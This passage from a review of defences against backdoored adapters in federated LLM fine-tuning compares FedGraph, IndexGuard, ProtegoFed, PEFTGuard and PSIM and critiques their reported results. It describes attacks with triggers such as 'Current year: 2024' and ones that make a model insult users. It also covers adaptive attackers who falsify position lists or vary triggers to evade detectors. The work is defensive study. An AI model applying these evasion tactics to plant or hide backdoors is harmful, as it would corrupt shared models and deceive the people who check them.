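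4. It groups clients with similar numbers, accepts only a group that contains more than half of all clients, and excludes everyone else from the average.

In one example with four attackers and six honest clients, each attacker had three links and the honest clients had none. In another, each honest client had five links. The method therefore works whether or not the honest clients agree with one another, as long as most of them have a similar place in the network.

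The experiments used LoRA on three language models with about seven billion weights each. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. One of the attacks makes the model insult the user when the trigger appears. On Llama 2 7B, plain averaging gave an ASR between 44% and 92% for five versions of this attack, and FedGraph reduced all five to 0%. FedGraph detected 95.5% of the malicious clients on average and wrongly excluded 2.3% of the honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed, two older filters, detected 16% and 23% of the malicious clients, and each excluded about half of the honest ones.

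The paper's summary states that FedGraph consistently cuts the ASR below 10%, but many values in the paper's results are higher. On film-review sentiment, the ASR with FedGraph was between 29% and 50%. Most of these apparent successes were probably correct answers or ordinary errors, since the same models gave the target label in 30 to 50% of cases without the trigger. Other exceptions look more like real failures. In one attack on Llama 2 7B, triggered by the words "Current year: 2024", the ASR with FedGraph was 21% for harmful answers, compared with 0% without the trigger.

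It is also unclear how well FedGraph preserves ordinary performance. In the test of text quality, perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with every other method. Fluent text should have a perplexity far below 353, so all the models in that test may have produced poor text.

Chen and colleagues created non-IID data by dividing texts by length, so they did not test the mixture of subjects that defeated every rule in the medical and mathematical experiment. FedGraph might cope with an even mixture. If clients link only to others in their own group, six medical and six mathematical clients would have five links each, while three attackers would have two each. But with nine medical and three mathematical clients, the mathematical clients would also have two links each, and the server could not distinguish them from the attackers by their number of links.

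Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, look for agreement in a much smaller piece of information. Each client lists the $K$ positions in its module whose values changed most during local training, and sends the server this list without the values. For two clients with lists $S_i$ and $S_j$, the server calculates

$$\text{overlap}_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{K}$$

If each list has 1,000 positions and two clients share 330 of them, the overlap is 0.33. The server divides the clients into two groups by overlap and assumes the larger one is honest. It flags the smaller group if the overlap within it is unusually high, and the remaining clients then send their actual updates. The idea is that learning the same trigger makes attackers change many of the same positions, while honest clients with varied data share fewer.

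The difference can be small. In one example with 30 clients, nine of them malicious, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.41 between two attackers, 0.24 to 0.33 between two honest clients, and 0.20 to 0.29 between an attacker and an honest client. A single pair therefore provides little evidence, so the method depends on averages over groups.

The published rule looks too strict for this example. It requires the smaller group's average overlap to be at least 0.05 above the median of the two groups' averages. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the averages have to be at least 0.10 apart. In the example they are about 0.33 and 0.29, so the rule would not flag the attackers. The experiments may have used a looser version.

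The reported detection rates are nevertheless very high. In tests with 30 clients, six of which were malicious and had each poisoned 5% of their data, IndexGuard classified 98.2% to 100% of clients correctly, depending on the task and trigger. (Calling every client honest would score 80%.) The lowest figures were 97.2% when the clients' data differed strongly (Dirichlet $\alpha$ = 0.1) and 95.4% when there were 100 clients.

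Without a defence, the ASR reached 100% in two full training runs. With IndexGuard it stayed low throughout, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% for BERT on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% for Llama 2 7B on news articles. Dogani and colleagues attribute this loss to the removal of the malicious clients, whose data were mostly clean.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual clients' updates, but this also prevents it from inspecting them for attacks. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives only the altered updates, which look random, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the updates together.

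If three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 10 and the server learns only their sum, 15, it cannot compute the median, 3, or notice that one update is much larger than the others. All four rules in Li and colleagues' test need the individual updates, as do FLAME, FreqFed and FedGraph, which compares every pair. A federation that uses these defences has to let the server see each client's module, so clients lose some privacy.

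IndexGuard avoids much of this conflict by checking clients before averaging their updates. The server uses the lists of positions to choose which clients to admit, then runs secure aggregation on those clients alone. The check added less than 0.2% to the time per round on both BERT and a Llama model with three billion weights.

The positions still reveal something about a client's training. To hide them, the clients can scramble each position with a shared secret that changes every round. Equal positions give equal scrambled codes, so the server can still count the overlap. But if one client passes the secret to the server, the protection fails for every client.

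Defences that run on the clients or on the finished model don't conflict with secure aggregation. They include realignment, resetting a little of the module at a time, and PSIM, a detector that examines inputs after training. SABRE-FL, the filter for shared prompts, could probably be combined with secure aggregation too, because it inspects vectors that clients send separately from their prompts.

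### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that looks for agreement among clients depends on several attackers behaving alike. Chen and colleagues found that FedGraph detected a lone attacker in only 30 to 40% of cases. They argue that this matters little because a lone attacker was weak. Under plain averaging, the lone attacker's ASR was 0% for three of the five attacks and 13% and 37% for the other two. When the researchers doubled the size of malicious updates to compensate, the shared model produced nonsense.

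The argument is less convincing for intermediate numbers of attackers. With three attackers out of ten clients, FedGraph detected only 17% of the malicious clients in the "Current year: 2024" attack, and the attack success rate was 34% with FedGraph and 31% without it. In the other four attacks, FedGraph detected 73 to 80% of the malicious clients, and the success rate was 0%. The tests varied the number of attackers and the share of poisoned data, but did not include attackers who knew about the defence and deliberately made their updates less alike.

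Dogani and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker trains on poisoned data as usual but sends the server a partly false list of positions, which makes the attacker look more like an honest client. The table shows the results for different shares of the distinguishing positions taken from the attacker's true list. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector ranks clients no better than chance, and 1.0 means it ranks them perfectly.

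| Share from the true list | Clients classified correctly | AUC | ASR after ten rounds without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.55 | 55.1% |
| 30% | 77.7% | 0.69 | 62.6% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 0.94 | 66.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 82.4% |

False reporting almost completely defeated the detector at the lowest setting. If the attackers again made up a fifth of the clients, labelling every client honest would be 80% accurate, which is better than the detector's 71.2%. The researchers describe a tradeoff because the attacks that were hardest to detect were also weaker, but an ASR of 55% is still a serious backdoor. It is unclear why false reporting would weaken the attack. The false list changes the server's information about the client but not the module that the client trains, so something else probably differed between the runs.

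The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client prove that its list matches its hidden update without revealing the update. In a prototype, creating a proof took about four seconds and checking it took less than one. But the prototype handled only 32 hidden values, while the rank-8 LoRA for Llama 2 7B has 4.2 million. Such a proof also only prevents the client from lying about which positions changed, and cannot show that the client trained on clean data.

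Attackers can also use different triggers so that their updates have less in common, but this weakens the attack. With three attackers among ten clients, a shared trigger reached an ASR of nearly 99% by round nine, while three different triggers averaged 33% by round ten. For this case, Dogani and colleagues use a modified rule that also flags groups that overlap unusually little with the majority. It classified 90 to 100% of clients correctly. However, if the modified rule flags nobody, it still excludes the group least like the majority, so in a federation without attackers it would always remove some honest clients.

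Both defences also assume that most clients are honest, and neither checks the low-rank product $BA$. FedGraph compares the adapter parameters as clients send them, and IndexGuard compares positions in the same parameters. Both may therefore share the weakness described earlier, in which acceptable factors have a harmful product, although neither paper tests this.

### Poisoned examples held by honest clients

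Zhao, Hu and Liu found that filters for updates fail once most clients carry the backdoor. In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the clients instead clean their own data before training. *ProtegoFed* assumes that the clients and the server are honest, and that the attacker can only supply some of the examples that clients collect from users or outside datasets.

The defence looks at each example's gradient, the change that the example would make to the model. For a gradient matrix $g$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, it computes

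$$\hat g = C_M\, g\, C_N^{\top}$$

where $C_M$ and $C_N$ are fixed matrices that perform a discrete cosine transform, the operation that JPEG compression applies to pictures. The result describes $g$ as a mixture of slowly and rapidly varying patterns. A typical backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, and earlier research found that models learn such a mapping faster and that it shows up more at low frequencies. Poisoned examples should therefore form a cluster of their own.

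A client may be unable to find that cluster on its own. Zhao and colleagues gave ten clients a dataset of factual questions, poisoned a tenth of each client's examples, and had each client run GraCeFul, an existing filter of this kind, on its own data. With Llama as the base model and a trigger word, the filter found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and most of the examples it flagged were clean. The ASR fell from 99.8% to 86.3%. With Vicuna and a trigger sentence, the filter found 79% of the poisoned examples and cut the ASR from 91.2% to 22.0%.

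Small datasets make clustering unreliable, and a client with mostly poisoned examples might take them for the normal ones. ProtegoFed therefore adds a comparison between clients:

1. Each client transforms its examples' gradients, reduces them to fewer numbers and clusters them.
2. It sends the server the centre of its main cluster, but no examples.
3. The server clusters the centres from all the clients.
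4. The clients use the result to decide which of their own examples are poisoned, and remove them.

Zhao and colleagues report that this filter identified 92 to 100% of poisoned examples on four datasets and reduced the ASR to almost zero. Finding 92% may well be enough, because in their test a backdoor began to appear when about 2% of the data was poisoned. If a tenth of the data is poisoned and the filter misses 8% of that, less than 1% of the remaining data is poisoned.

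Filtering examples on the client keeps the clean ones, which would be lost if the server excluded the client. It also works with secure aggregation, because it happens before the client computes an update, although the cluster centres that clients send may reveal something about their data. The main limitation is that clients have to cooperate, since a malicious client can skip the filter or send a false centre. The ProtegoFed paper therefore presents the method as an addition to filters for malicious clients, and reports that the two work together.

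The method also needs most examples across the federation to be clean, although individual clients may hold mostly poisoned data. A backdoor with varied outputs could, in principle, be harder to detect. If it produces a different harmful answer to each question, the poisoned examples no longer map many inputs to one output, so the low-frequency sign may be weaker.

### Judging an adapter by its weights

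Sun, Cong and colleagues published PEFTGuard, a classifier that detects backdoored adapters, in 2025. They trained it on PADBench, their collection of 13,300 adapters labelled as clean or backdoored. According to Dogani and colleagues, the classifier uses the adapter's weights in the attention layers. It needs no triggered examples and doesn't have to run the base model.

In Dogani and colleagues' comparison, PEFTGuard's accuracy was 99% on ordinary classification tasks and 100% on adapters that had learned to give toxic answers. IndexGuard scored about the same. PEFTGuard needs a large labelled collection and the actual weights. IndexGuard needs neither, but it can only compare clients with one another, whereas PEFTGuard can check a single adapter.

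PEFTGuard's main weakness in principle is its dependence on a labelled collection. The classifier may fail on a backdoor unlike those it was trained on, or on a new kind of module. Dogani and colleagues doubt that labelled collections can keep up with new models. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could also try to train an adapter that evades it.

In a federation, the server could use PEFTGuard to check every client's module, but secure aggregation would prevent this. It could also check the shared module after averaging, which secure aggregation does not hide. Clients could make the same check themselves, which would offer some protection against a dishonest server. However, a classifier trained on adapters from single users might not recognise a backdoor in a module averaged from many clients. The comparison above does not cover this use.

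### Which route each defence covers

Defences that inspect updates, adapters or client data cannot find a backdoor in the frozen base model, because the clients' modules are clean. PSIM covers that case, but it misses a backdoor that a malicious client puts in the module, because its detector replaces that module with one of its own. A federation therefore needs at least two defences to protect against both.

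| Defence | What it inspects | Route of entry it covers | Does the server need individual updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation rules | Clients' updates | A minority of malicious clients, if honest clients are similar | Yes |
| FedGraph | Similarity between updates | Several malicious clients with a shared goal | Yes |
| IndexGuard | Positions that changed most | Several malicious clients with a shared goal | No |
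| ProtegoFed | Gradients of training examples | Poisoned data held by honest clients | No |
| PEFTGuard | Adapter weights | A backdoored module from a client, a publisher or the server | Only to check each client |
| Realignment | Nothing | Loss of refusals, whichever client caused it | No |
| Parameter reset | Nothing | Malicious clients that have left | No |
| PSIM | Inputs to the finished model | A poisoned base model | No |
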